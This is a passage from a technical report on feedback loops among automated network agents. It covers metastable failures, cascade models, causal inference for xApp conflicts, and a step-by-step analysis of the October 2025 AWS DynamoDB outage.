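| 1 | Energy saving: B's load is 35% | few customers near B | lower B's power | 80% | 25% | 2% |
| 2 | Load balancing: A's load is 80% | more customers near A | move phones to B sooner | 72% | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | Handover tuning: 6% of handovers fail | phones move too early | make phones wait longer | 82% | 23% | 3% |
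| 4 | Energy saving: B's load is 23% | fewer customers near B than before | lower B's power again | 88% | 17% | 5% |

Every reading in the table is correct. The two loads add up to 105% in every row, because customer demand never changes. A's load rises in round 1 because B's weaker signal reaches fewer phones, but the load balancer treats the rise as new demand. It sends phones into an area that B no longer covers well, so handovers fail.

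The handover tuner then halves the failure rate, a success by its own indicator, but does so by keeping phones on the crowded cell. In round 4 the energy-saving agent sees the result of its own first action and the handover tuner's, and mistakes it for a fall in demand. None of the three agents reads the combined load, which would have revealed the mistake.

### Separating an agent's own effect

Causal inference methods estimate what an action changes, as distinct from what happens at the same time. The most direct method is to vary the action deliberately. In the equation above, agent A could toss a coin in each interval to decide whether to move *p* up or down by one unit. If B's changes keep lowering the indicator by 5, it moves by −3 when A raises *p* and by −7 when A lowers it. Half the difference is 2, the true value of *a*, which A can calculate without knowing what B is doing.

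B's contribution will vary in practice, but the coin keeps it from favouring either direction, so it averages out over many trials. If other influences have a standard deviation of *σ*, and A makes *n* moves each way, the standard error of its estimate is *σ*/√(2*n*). With *σ* = 4, sixteen trials reduce the standard error to 1. An xApp that acts every half second can complete them in eight seconds. A function that must wait 100 minutes for each result, as in the simulation by Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, needs more than a day. Customers also receive the worse setting in half of the trials.

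Agents can instead take turns. If B changes nothing while A acts, the term *b*Δ*q* is zero and any remaining movement comes from A or from outside. Google advises running only one canary at a time because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's measurements. But taking turns slows the agents down. If twenty agents each need ten seconds for their effects to settle, each can act only once every 200 seconds, which is far too slow for most xApps.

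Measuring a group without the change over the same period helps to rule out outside causes such as evening traffic, but the groups must not affect each other. Google warns that a faulty new version can damage the servers used for comparison if both depend on the same resources. Neighbouring cells have the same problem because they share phones and interfere with each other.

When experiments are impractical, an agent can use known dependencies to compare results under similar conditions. Suppose an agent raises power only on crowded evenings. Phones receive 20 Mbit/s in quiet hours at normal power. On crowded evenings, they receive 8 Mbit/s at normal power and 10 Mbit/s at higher power. Comparing higher power with quiet hours suggests that raising power halves the speed, but comparing only crowded evenings shows a gain of 2 Mbit/s. Crowding is a confounder, a factor that influences both the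 action and the result. If the agent raised power on every crowded evening, the data would contain no fair comparison, and the agent could get one only by deliberately varying the power.

*RANalyzer* (2026) applies this kind of adjustment to new releases of 5G software. It predicts performance from radio conditions and traffic, then attributes any remaining difference in performance to the software. On more than two years of data, covering 69 releases and over 8,600 tests, it distinguished tests that went badly because of poor radio conditions from those that went badly because of the code. The study did not involve agents reacting to one another.

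### Causal inference applied to xApps

Sharma and colleagues applied causal inference to xApp conflicts in 2025. They first trained models to predict three indicators from four parameters, and used them to find which parameters mattered most for each indicator. They drew a causal diagram from these results. For each arrow in the diagram, they then estimated the average effect of a one-unit change in the cause, adjusting for confounders. Bandwidth, for example, limits how many resource blocks are available, so without this adjustment the effect of one can be mistaken for that of the other.

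| Change | Indicator | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dB more power | throughput | +0.044 Mbit/s |
| 1 dB more power | spectral efficiency | +0.0025 |
| 1 dB more power | share of data blocks with errors | −0.018 |
| 1 MHz more bandwidth | spectral efficiency | −0.0032 |
| 1 more antenna | throughput | −0.008 Mbit/s |

An operator could use such figures to fill in *a* and *b*. If one xApp added a decibel of power and another added a megahertz of bandwidth, the two changes together would lower spectral efficiency by about 0.0007, and nothing would prompt the power xApp to reverse its change.

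The averages hide large differences between network conditions. For most samples, an extra decibel raised spectral efficiency by only about 0.001, less than half the average effect. An agent that relied on the average would usually overestimate the effect of its own action and might look for another cause of the shortfall.

Sharma and colleagues checked their estimates by substituting a random variable for the parameter, adding an artificial confounder and repeating the analysis on parts of the data. The estimates passed, but these checks cannot detect an arrow missing from the diagram. For instance, the diagram has no arrow from bandwidth to throughput, so the study gives no estimate of that effect. The small loss of throughput from an additional antenna is also unexpected and should be checked on a more realistic network.

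No xApps were running in the simulation, which is the larger limitation. The simulation also drew the parameters at random, which removed most confounding in advance. In a live network, agents choose parameters in response to the indicators and to the effects of other agents' choices. The study shows how to calculate the effects once suitable data exist, but not whether the method can separate the effects of agents that react to each other.

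Djidjev and Kaminski included feedback in their synthetic network, where fixed-rule controllers change parameters whenever an indicator leaves its preferred range. Their method learns an indicator's normal variation from intervals in which no parameter changes. It then flags any movement well outside that variation as a response to some controller, but does not identify which one.

When a control step was twice the size of the outside variation, the method found 13% of the true responses. At six times the variation, it found 99%, but about a quarter of the movements it flagged were false. Small changes are therefore harder to trace, even though operators often prefer them for safety.

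The method also requires intervals in which no agent changes anything, and these become rarer as the number of agents grows. If twenty agents each make changes in 10% of intervals, independently of one another, about 12% of intervals have no changes. If each makes changes in half of the intervals, the share falls to about one in a million.

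## When reactions grow into a chain reaction

A disturbance that passes from one agent to the next may fade within a few rounds or grow into an outage. The outcome depends on how strongly agents correct errors, how old their measurements are, how many further actions each action triggers, how much spare capacity there is, and whether an overloaded system creates extra work for itself. Small mathematical models can isolate these factors. In the examples below that don't name a study, the figures are invented and the agents follow fixed rules.

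### Corrections that arrive late

Let *e*(*t*) be the gap between an indicator and its target at step *t*. At each step an agent corrects a fraction *k* of the gap, but its measurement is *d* steps old:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* · *e*(*t* − *d*).

Without delay, the right-hand side is (1 − *k*) · *e*(*t*), so the error shrinks for any *k* between 0 and 2. Even at *k* = 1.2, an error of 10 becomes −2 and then 0.4.

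A delay of one step cuts the safe range in half. Trying a solution of the form *e*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ gives

*z*² − *z* + *k* = 0.

The two roots multiply to *k*. For *k* between 0 and 1/4, the error fades without swinging. When *k* exceeds 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, each of size √*k*, so the error swings back and forth and the swings change by a factor of √*k* per step. The swings shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

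Now suppose two agents read the same indicator and each corrects with *k* = 0.6, so their combined *k* is 1.2. In the table, the error is zero before step 0, when it jumps to 10.

| Step | One agent, *k* = 0.6 | Two agents, total 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
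| 8 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

The damage happens at step 3, when the error has already fallen to −2 but both agents are still working from the reading of 10 and together subtract another 12. An operator who tested either agent alone would have approved it. Adding an agent later can cause the same problem. Two agents with *k* = 0.45 are stable together, but a third raises the total to 1.35, which is unstable.

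For longer delays, *k* must be below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), which is 0.62 for two steps, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten. A single agent with *k* = 0.6 therefore becomes unstable if its measurements arrive three steps late instead of one. Since overload can delay telemetry, an agent that has worked for years may start to overcorrect during an incident, even though its code has not changed.

In a real network, the swings stop growing when a parameter reaches its highest or lowest permitted value. The parameter may then keep jumping between those two values.

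### Actions that trigger other actions

Many agents do nothing until an indicator crosses a threshold. Let *R* be the average number of further actions that one action triggers. The first action leads to *R* others on average, those lead to *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The average chain is 5 actions long at *R* = 0.8 and 20 at *R* = 0.95, so a fairly small increase in *R* makes it four times as long. When *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value.

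Adding agents raises *R*. If an action moves indicators that four other agents read, and each of them responds one time in five, *R* is 0.8. A fifth such agent raises *R* to 1.

Chain sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of actions that each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then at *R* = 0.95, 39% of chains end with the first action, but the standard deviation of the total number of actions is 87, more than four times the mean. Even at *R* = 1.2, about 69% of chains die out by chance, while the rest keep growing until they run out of agents to trigger. A long record of small, harmless chains is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

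*R* will vary in practice. On a busy evening more indicators are close to their thresholds, so the same action triggers more responses than it would at night. Estimating *R* from live data would also require knowing which action triggered which, and ordinary measurement reports don't record that.

### Load that moves to the remaining nodes

Ten nodes each have a capacity of 100 and carry a load of 85. If one fails and the others share its load equally, each of the nine carries 94.4. If two fail, the remaining eight carry 106.3 each, which overloads them all, and every further failure adds to the load on the rest.

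In general, if *m* of *n* nodes fail, each survivor carries *nL*/(*n* − *m*), where *L* is the original load per node. With capacity *C*, the survivors cope if

*L*/*C* ≤ 1 − *m*/*n*.

Ten nodes can therefore run at 90% of capacity and survive one failure, but have to stay at or below 80% to survive two.

Whether the eight overloaded nodes fail depends on the agents around them. Together, the nodes could still serve 800 of the 850 units of demand, or 94%. If a load balancer removes them because they respond too slowly to health checks, the 6% shortfall becomes a complete outage.

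Sharing the load among all survivors is the favourable case, but in a mobile network, phones can only move to cells whose signal reaches them. If the ten nodes form a ring and a failed node's load goes only to its two neighbours, each neighbour carries 127.5 after a single failure. Both then fail and pass even more load to the next pair.

The jump can be much larger when one component shields another from load. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests per second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the operator can accept 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle.

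### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some systems stay down after the original problem is gone, commonly because of retries. A client program that gets no answer within a set time (the timeout) sends its request again. This helps when a single message is lost but adds work when the server is already behind.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

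A queue of 100 requests takes about ten seconds to clear, which is longer than the timeout. The server spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned, while the clients send up to four copies of each request, for a combined total of as many as 38 requests per second. Without retries, the queue would have shrunk by half a request per second and cleared in about 200 seconds. When Alvaro and colleagues throttled new requests to 8 per second, the simulated system recovered quickly.

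The tipping point is easier to calculate in a second simulation, from Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues' *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026). The server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, which leaves room for five more. The client program repeats each unanswered request every four steps, so twenty overdue requests produce five retries per step and use up the spare capacity. With more than twenty, the queue grows, more requests become overdue and the number of retries rises again.

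The server also loses useful capacity by answering duplicates of requests it has already served. To keep up, it has to complete 30 new requests in every 35 it handles, so once more than one in seven is a duplicate, it falls behind even at full speed. In the simulation, a mild surge caused only a brief disruption, but after a more severe one, useful work collapsed and did not recover.

Engineers call it congestive collapse when a system is so busy with delayed and repeated work that it completes almost none of it. One of Amazon's internal systems collapsed this way during the October 2025 outage.

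### Research on metastable failures

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave such persistent breakdowns a common name and framework, which distinguishes three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a temporary overload can push it into the metastable failure state, where a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

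Brooker (2021), an engineer, recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research. Huang and colleagues also say the phenomenon is old. They list "retry storms", "death spirals" and "persistent congestion" among its earlier names, and credit Bronson and colleagues with showing what these failures have in common.

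Huang and colleagues put a number on the boundary between stable and vulnerable. Let *C* be normal capacity, *w*ₗ the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *w*꜀ the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. The system is certain to recover if its normal load is below

*C*/(*w*ₗ · *w*꜀).

If clients retry at most twice, each request can arrive three times, so *w*ₗ is 3. A system that can handle 1,000 requests per second, and keeps that capacity when overloaded, is then stable below 333 requests per second. If overload can halve its capacity, the limit drops to 167. If clients can retry forever, no load is safe.

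An operator can use the formula to prove that a load is safe, but a load above the limit may be safe too. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, with up to four copies of each request, the formula gives a limit of 2.5 requests per second, yet the system recovered at 8.

*It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible. Charapko's slides give a hypothetical system with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second, a normal load of 750 and a stable region below 500. It spends all its time in the vulnerable state, as most efficient systems do. Whether it recovers from an overload then depends on how fast the feedback builds up. Huang and colleagues prove that the system will still recover if the combined amplification stays below *C*/*L*, its capacity divided by its normal load, while the overload lasts. In this example, the limit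 is 1,000/750, or 1.33. If retries increased the load by 10% of its normal level every minute, engineers would have a little over three minutes to remove the trigger.

### Incidents in production

To find out how common such failures are, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 21 metastable failures at cloud providers, smaller companies and software projects, and added a detailed case from inside Twitter. Some of the 21:

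| Date | Service | Trigger | What kept it down | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Amazon virtual servers and databases | network configuration change | retries | 66.7 |
| June 2013 | Spotify | load from an unexpected dependency between services | retries, extra logging of errors | 8.3 |
| March 2019 | Gmail, Google Drive and others | load spike and configuration change | cascading overload | 4.2 |
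| July 2020 | Microsoft Azure databases | load imbalance and hidden configuration fault | cascading overload | 2.7 |
| June 2021 | IBM Cloud name services and others | software fault | retries | 73.5 |

Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. About 45% began with an engineering error, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, and 45% had more than one trigger. Engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover from over half of the failures. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over about a decade were of this type.

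These figures describe failures serious enough for a public report, and the researchers selected them by looking for signs of feedback, so the survey gives no rate for ordinary operations. Some reports were so brief that Huang and colleagues could only call the failure plausibly metastable. Still, the survey shows that several large providers have had outages of this kind.

The Twitter case did not depend on retries. During a test at peak load, requests queued up in one service and filled its memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory a program no longer needs, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the share of successful requests stayed below target for many minutes, until the service restarted.

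The feedback in these incidents came from fixed-rule mechanisms. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) say that research on the corresponding risks among interacting AI agents is just beginning.

### Loops of components that each try to recover

Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to defining a metastable failure as lasting overload, because that definition describes a symptom and misses failures that take other forms. They studied an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept oscillating.

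A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, or heartbeat. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager treated it as crashed, put it to sleep and woke a replacement. This worked until several servers crashed at once. The remaining ones became so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep as well. Sleep took effect immediately, but waking a server took much longer. By the time the replacements started, most of the old servers were asleep, so the new ones were overloaded and missed their heartbeats too. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

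This case has all the elements of the simpler models. Load moved to the remaining servers, the correction arrived late, and the manager's response to the overload increased it. The manager's rule also treated a missing heartbeat as a sign of a crash, when here it was a sign of overload.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe such loops in general by measuring how far each component is from a good state. This distance is zero in a good state, and the component's own actions never increase it. In the retry example, the server's distance is the part of the queue it cannot clear in one step, and the client program's is the number of unanswered requests beyond the first 20.

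A metastable fault is a closed loop in which every component has some action that can push the next one further from its good state, or fail to bring it closer. The retry example has such a loop, since retries lengthen the server's queue and the client's real requests wait while the server answers duplicates. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that if each component can recover once those that influence it have recovered, a metastable failure requires a loop of this kind. Such a loop does not always cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order and timing of the actions.

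The result suggests that engineers can check a network with many agents without simulating every combination. They can test components in pairs, mark each harmful influence as an arrow, and look for closed loops. The check can miss a loop if any of its influences isn't listed. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite an incident in which an air-conditioning fault made a server overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, and a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The loop ran through temperature, which few software designers would include in a model.

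For the gaming platform, Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that takes the same actions but waits longer before putting servers to sleep. The wait must be longer than the time a server needs to wake plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. This keeps the old servers working until their replacements are ready. The proof that this always restores enough servers is for a simplified model in which crashes eventually stop, commands arrive reliably and overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

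### Predicting the tipping point

Engineers want to find vulnerable settings before they lead to an outage. Load tests can reveal them, but each may take a day or more to set up and run, according to Alvaro and colleagues. The researchers instead use a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is defined by the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be retried. Plotting the most likely direction from each state takes milliseconds and shows where the system tends to recover and where the backlog tends to grow.

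The model needs correction with simulation data. For the server with a nine-second timeout, the best fit used 10.54 seconds. The tipping point is also less sharp than it looks in the plots, since the study places it at a queue length of 65, 75 or about 100 in different passages.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticise Markov models because they ignore how a system reached its present state. Two queues of 100 requests behave differently if one is full of duplicates. Their tool runs a simplified program many times and averages its movements. For a cluster of 40 servers, 1,000 runs took about three minutes and revealed the oscillation.

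*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining queueing models, simulators and service emulators, which differ in how much detail they include. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. For now, all of these methods require someone to describe the feedback first.

### Cascade risk in networks with delays

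Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, take a different approach and calculate how one agent's deviation changes the risk for others. They study consensus networks, in which agents try to agree on a number, such as a meeting time. Each agent moves its own value towards those of the agents it listens to, but receives their values after a delay *τ*. Random noise disturbs every agent:

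d*x*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *k*ᵢⱼ[*x*ⱼ(*t* − *τ*) − *x*ᵢ(*t* − *τ*)] d*t* + *b* d*w*ᵢ(*t*).

Here *k*ᵢⱼ is the strength with which agent *i* follows agent *j*, and *b* is the strength of the noise *w*ᵢ. The network is stable if *τ* < π/(2*λ*ₙ), where *λ*ₙ is calculated from all the connections and grows as they become stronger or more numerous. This condition is the continuous version of the earlier limit on delayed corrections, where the product of *k* and *d* also approaches π/2 for long delays.

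An agent fails if its value strays too far from the group average. Liu and colleagues measure this risk with average value-at-risk, which here is the average size of the worst 10% of deviations. If deviations follow a normal distribution around zero, the worst tenth begins at 1.64 standard deviations and averages 2.06. The researchers then recalculate this tail average for one agent, assuming that others have already failed. They convert it into an index that becomes infinite when the tail average reaches the failure threshold, so an infinite value does not mean that failure is certain.

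The effect of connectivity is clearest when every agent follows every other with strength 1. The variance of each agent's deviation is then

*σ*² = *b*² · (*n* − 1)/(2*n*²) · cos(*nτ*)/(1 − sin(*nτ*)).

For a delay of 0.05, which Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, the formula gives the following values in units of *b*²:

| Agents | Variance without delay | Variance with delay |
|---|---|---|
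| 5 | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.081 |
| 30 | 0.016 | 0.455 |

More connections always help when there is no delay, because noise averages out, but with delay the benefit disappears by 20 agents and the network becomes unstable at 32. Liu and colleagues also observe that greater connectivity does not always reduce the risk, and they prove that delay sets a lower limit of about 1.53 · *b*²*τ*(*n* − 1)/*n* on the variance, whatever the pattern of connections. Doubling the delay doubles this limit, so the smallest achievable standard deviation rises by about 41%.

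The pattern of connections also affects where the risk appears. If the agents form a line, the risk falls with distance from the failed agent. If all agents are connected to each other, the risk is the same for every other agent. For a star, in which all agents communicate through a central one, Liu and colleagues report that the centre has the highest risk, but at the settings they list, their formulas give the centre a lower risk than the edge agents. When one of 20 agents at the edge deviates by 4, the expected shift is 0.03 at the centre and 0.22 at the other edge agents. The centre has the higher risk only when the delay is close to the limit of stability.

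The word "cascade" can be misleading here because deviations from the group average always add up to zero. If seven of 20 agents are each 4 above the average, the other 13 must be 2.15 below it on average, even if they never react to anyone. In the fully connected network, this arithmetic accounts for the entire expected shift. A failed agent also keeps following the same equation, so it passes no load to others and triggers no alarm.

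The simulated failures are also extreme. At the study's noise level, the standard deviation in the fully connected network is about 0.003, so a deviation of 4 is some 1,400 standard deviations from the average. The model would practically never produce such an event by itself. Liu and colleagues checked their lower limit on the risk index on 10,000 random networks and found no violations, but the test compares formulas with one another and uses no data from a working system.

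Clock synchronisation, an application Liu and colleagues mention, fits the assumptions fairly well because the devices share a goal and adjust towards each other. Network operations fit much less well. An energy-saving agent and a coverage agent do not seek agreement, and each acts on thresholds at its own pace. Delays differ between agents and grow under load, and connections change when a cell switches off. The formulas also describe long-run fluctuations around a steady state, but an outage moves the network away from that state. For an operator, the result about delay and connectivity is more useful than any particular risk value.

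## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a fault in one database service spread through much of the cloud platform that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs from northern Virginia. The agents involved were fixed-rule automation, not AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the start at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October and the end at 2:20 PM the next day. The original fault, an empty record in an address directory, lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of that period. Other automation, which the fault had set off or left with a backlog, caused the trouble for the rest of the time. Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, counts Signal, Slack and Zoom among the thousands of websites and apps that had problems.

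### The Planner and the Enactors

DynamoDB is a database service that many customers use and many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numeric address of a load balancer. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their capacity changes often, so AWS uses software to maintain the DNS records.

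Two kinds of agent shared this work. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and wrote plans listing which ones to use and each one's share of traffic. The DNS Enactors applied the plans by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS ran three Enactors, each in a separate availability zone (a group of data centres), so that updates would continue if one zone failed. All three did the same job independently.

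Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, explained the procedure in a talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor built a new set of records next to the old ones, then redirected DynamoDB's public name to the new set. Old sets stayed available for a while in case operators wanted to switch back, and a clean-up step later deleted the oldest. DynamoDB had several public names, or endpoints, for different kinds of connection. An Enactor had to lock an endpoint before changing it, and if another Enactor already held the lock, the first one waited and tried again.

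### How the record became empty

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in force. It made this check only once, before it started.
2. It failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The Planner meanwhile kept producing new plans.
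3. A second Enactor applied one of the new plans to every endpoint and began the clean-up.
4. The first Enactor finally got the lock for the main endpoint and replaced the new plan with its own old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, because it was many generations older than the one the second Enactor had just applied. The main endpoint now had no addresses.

In Howard's illustration of the gap, which uses made-up numbers, one Enactor still holds plan 110 while the others have reached 145 and 146. The designers had allowed for an older plan replacing a newer one, since the next update would correct it, but not for one old enough to be deleted. Gergely writes that the Planner had also sped up, but AWS says only that it kept running. According to Kazuya's transcript, most of the plans dealt with changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited, and with fewer plans the fault would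 have stayed hidden.

The next update should have repaired the damage, but a rollback record prevented it. Whenever an Enactor changed an endpoint, it also updated this record to point to the plan that had just been active. It made both changes in one transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. With the active plan gone, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle that case, so every update failed on all three Enactors until people stepped in. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the multiple Enactors, locks, clean-up, transactions and rollback record all existed to make the system more reliable.

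A lookup of DynamoDB's name now succeeded but returned no address, so programs could not connect. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. By 12:38 AM they had identified the DNS fault. Many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor, so they repaired some internal tools first and finished restoring the DNS records at 2:25 AM. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

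### Machines without leases

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, called instances, that run on physical machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each machine, which is a temporary record that the two are in contact. It renews the lease by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB and could not finish from 11:48 PM, so leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours.

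Instances that were already running continued normally. But a machine without a lease could not receive new instances, so customers who requested one got an "insufficient capacity" error even though the machines were still there. If the check had not needed DynamoDB, the leases would have remained valid, and most of the later failures would probably not have happened.

DynamoDB's recovery at 2:25 AM made EC2's problems worse. The manager tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out. Each failed attempt created another, which left the manager in congestive collapse.

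AWS had no established procedure for this situation. The engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting selected hosts of the manager, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 AM, three hours after the database had recovered, every machine had a lease again.

### Instances without a network

A new instance cannot communicate until another program, Network Manager, has distributed the instance's network settings. At 5:28 AM Network Manager began processing the changes that had accumulated during the night, including those for instances that customers had shut down. By 6:21 AM it was distributing settings late. EC2 could now start instances, but many had no working network connection.

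Engineers reduced the load on Network Manager, and delays were back to normal by 10:36 AM. They had also limited requests for new instances, which caused "request limit exceeded" errors for some customers. They began to relax the limits at 11:23 AM, and EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 PM.

### Health checks that failed on working nodes

AWS's Network Load Balancer can direct traffic to instances in several zones. It runs health checks on its own nodes and the instances behind them, and removes failing ones from DNS. From 5:30 AM, some checks failed on nodes and instances that were working.

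AWS said the cause was that the health-check system had brought new instances into service before their network settings arrived. This wording does not make clear whether the new instances were running the checks or being checked. The results alternated between pass and fail, which fits the first reading better, because a node would pass when a connected instance tested it and fail when an unconnected one did.

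Every failed check took a node or instance out of service, and the next successful check put it back. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, which triggered automatic failover between zones and removed more working capacity. Customers' connections failed where the remaining capacity could not carry the traffic.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, but engineers did not switch off automatic failover until 9:36 AM. All the healthy nodes then returned to service, and the additional connection errors stopped.

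Lambda, which runs customers' code without requiring them to manage servers, lost capacity in another way. From 7:04 AM, automation responded to failed health checks by terminating instances that Lambda's internal systems ran on. Lambda could not replace them quickly because EC2 was still having trouble launching instances. Engineers slowed less urgent work to save capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. Lambda had enough capacity again by 11:27 AM and finished its backlog at 2:15 PM.

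### Misreading, overload and dependency

The table separates what each agent observed from the assumption built into its rule.

| Time and agent | Observed | Assumed | Did | What was true | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 11:48 PM, first Enactor | its plan was newer when it checked | its plan was still newer | installed the plan | a much newer plan was in force | misreading |
| 11:48 PM, clean-up | a very old plan | nothing was using it | deleted it | it had just become the active plan | misreading |
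| From 11:48 PM, all Enactors | no active plan for the rollback record | there is always an active plan | abandoned every update | a new plan would have restored service | blocked repair |
| 11:48 PM to 2:24 AM, DropletWorkflow Manager | unfinished checks and expired leases | a machine without a lease cannot take new instances | stopped using it for new instances | the machine was running, but DynamoDB was unreachable | dependency |
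| 2:25 to 5:28 AM, DropletWorkflow Manager | lease attempts that timed out | another attempt would succeed | queued another attempt | the queue was causing the timeouts | overload |
| 6:21 to 10:36 AM, Network Manager | a backlog of changes | new instances could wait for their settings | delivered the settings late | other systems were already using the instances | overload |
| From 5:30 AM, health checks | failed tests | the node or instance had failed | removed it, then restored it | it worked, but network settings were missing elsewhere or late | misreading |
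| Until 9:36 AM, zone failover | late health checks | the zone was unhealthy | removed its capacity | the health-check system was overloaded | misreading caused by overload |
| From 7:04 AM, Lambda's automation | failed health checks | the instances were faulty | terminated them | the checks were unreliable and replacements scarce | misreading, then dependency |

Refusing to place new instances on machines with expired leases was a sensible precaution, because the manager could not check what was running on them. It could also count as a misreading, since the manager treated a lost connection to a database as a reason not to use a machine. Terminating an instance after an unreliable health check was much harder to justify, because EC2 could not readily supply another.

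Two smaller services also failed to identify faults correctly. AWS's support site moved to another region as intended, but a program that supplied account data then returned invalid data. The site was designed to ignore that program if it failed to respond, but it did respond, so the site accepted the data and locked out legitimate users. In Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, automation responded to expired login credentials by trying to replace the underlying instances. EC2 could not supply new ones, so some customers' clusters became stuck partway through the replacement. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the event.

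Other services failed only because they depended on services that were failing. Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, failed when DynamoDB did, and again when the load balancers and Lambda had problems. Callers heard busy tones or silence. AWS's account contains no evidence that Connect's own automation misinterpreted anything.

### How engineers stopped the chain

Most of the successful repairs reduced the workload or stopped an agent from acting. Engineers limited requests for new instances, restarted overloaded hosts and switched off automatic failover. Until they switched failover back on at 2:09 PM, a person would have had to remove any zone that really failed.

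They also switched off the Planner and Enactors in every AWS region, finishing at 5:38 AM, before they knew the exact cause. The existing DNS records stayed in place, and DynamoDB had enough spare capacity to run for some time without automatic updates.

AWS announced or reported the following changes:

- **DNS automation:** it fixed the race condition by 22 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. It also promised additional protection against incorrect plans.
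- **EC2 leases:** new tests would exercise the recovery of leases as well as normal operation at large scale.
- **Network settings:** the system that distributes them would accept new work according to the length of its queue.
- **Load balancers:** a limit would restrict how much capacity one load balancer could remove when failed health checks caused a zone failover.

The limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove reduces the damage from a false health-check result but does not make the checks more accurate. It also applies to each load balancer separately, so a large number of them could still remove a lot of capacity in total. In its report, AWS announces no change that would stop the health-check system from using instances before their network settings arrive.

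The DNS fault would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. Howard said that a test could run a million times without hitting the sequence that triggers it. After the outage, his colleagues built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states a system can reach, and used software to search it for violations. The original design was correct, but small changes to the code over the years had introduced the fault, so a formal model made at the design stage would have missed it. Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped the team compare the model with the code in production, though it also flagged some differences that were only simplifications in the model.

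Howard described a longer-term plan to divide DynamoDB into isolated units, each with its own DNS automation. A repeat of the fault would then affect one unit instead of a region. AWS had already divided other parts of DynamoDB this way, but not its DNS management.

### The Azure Front Door outages

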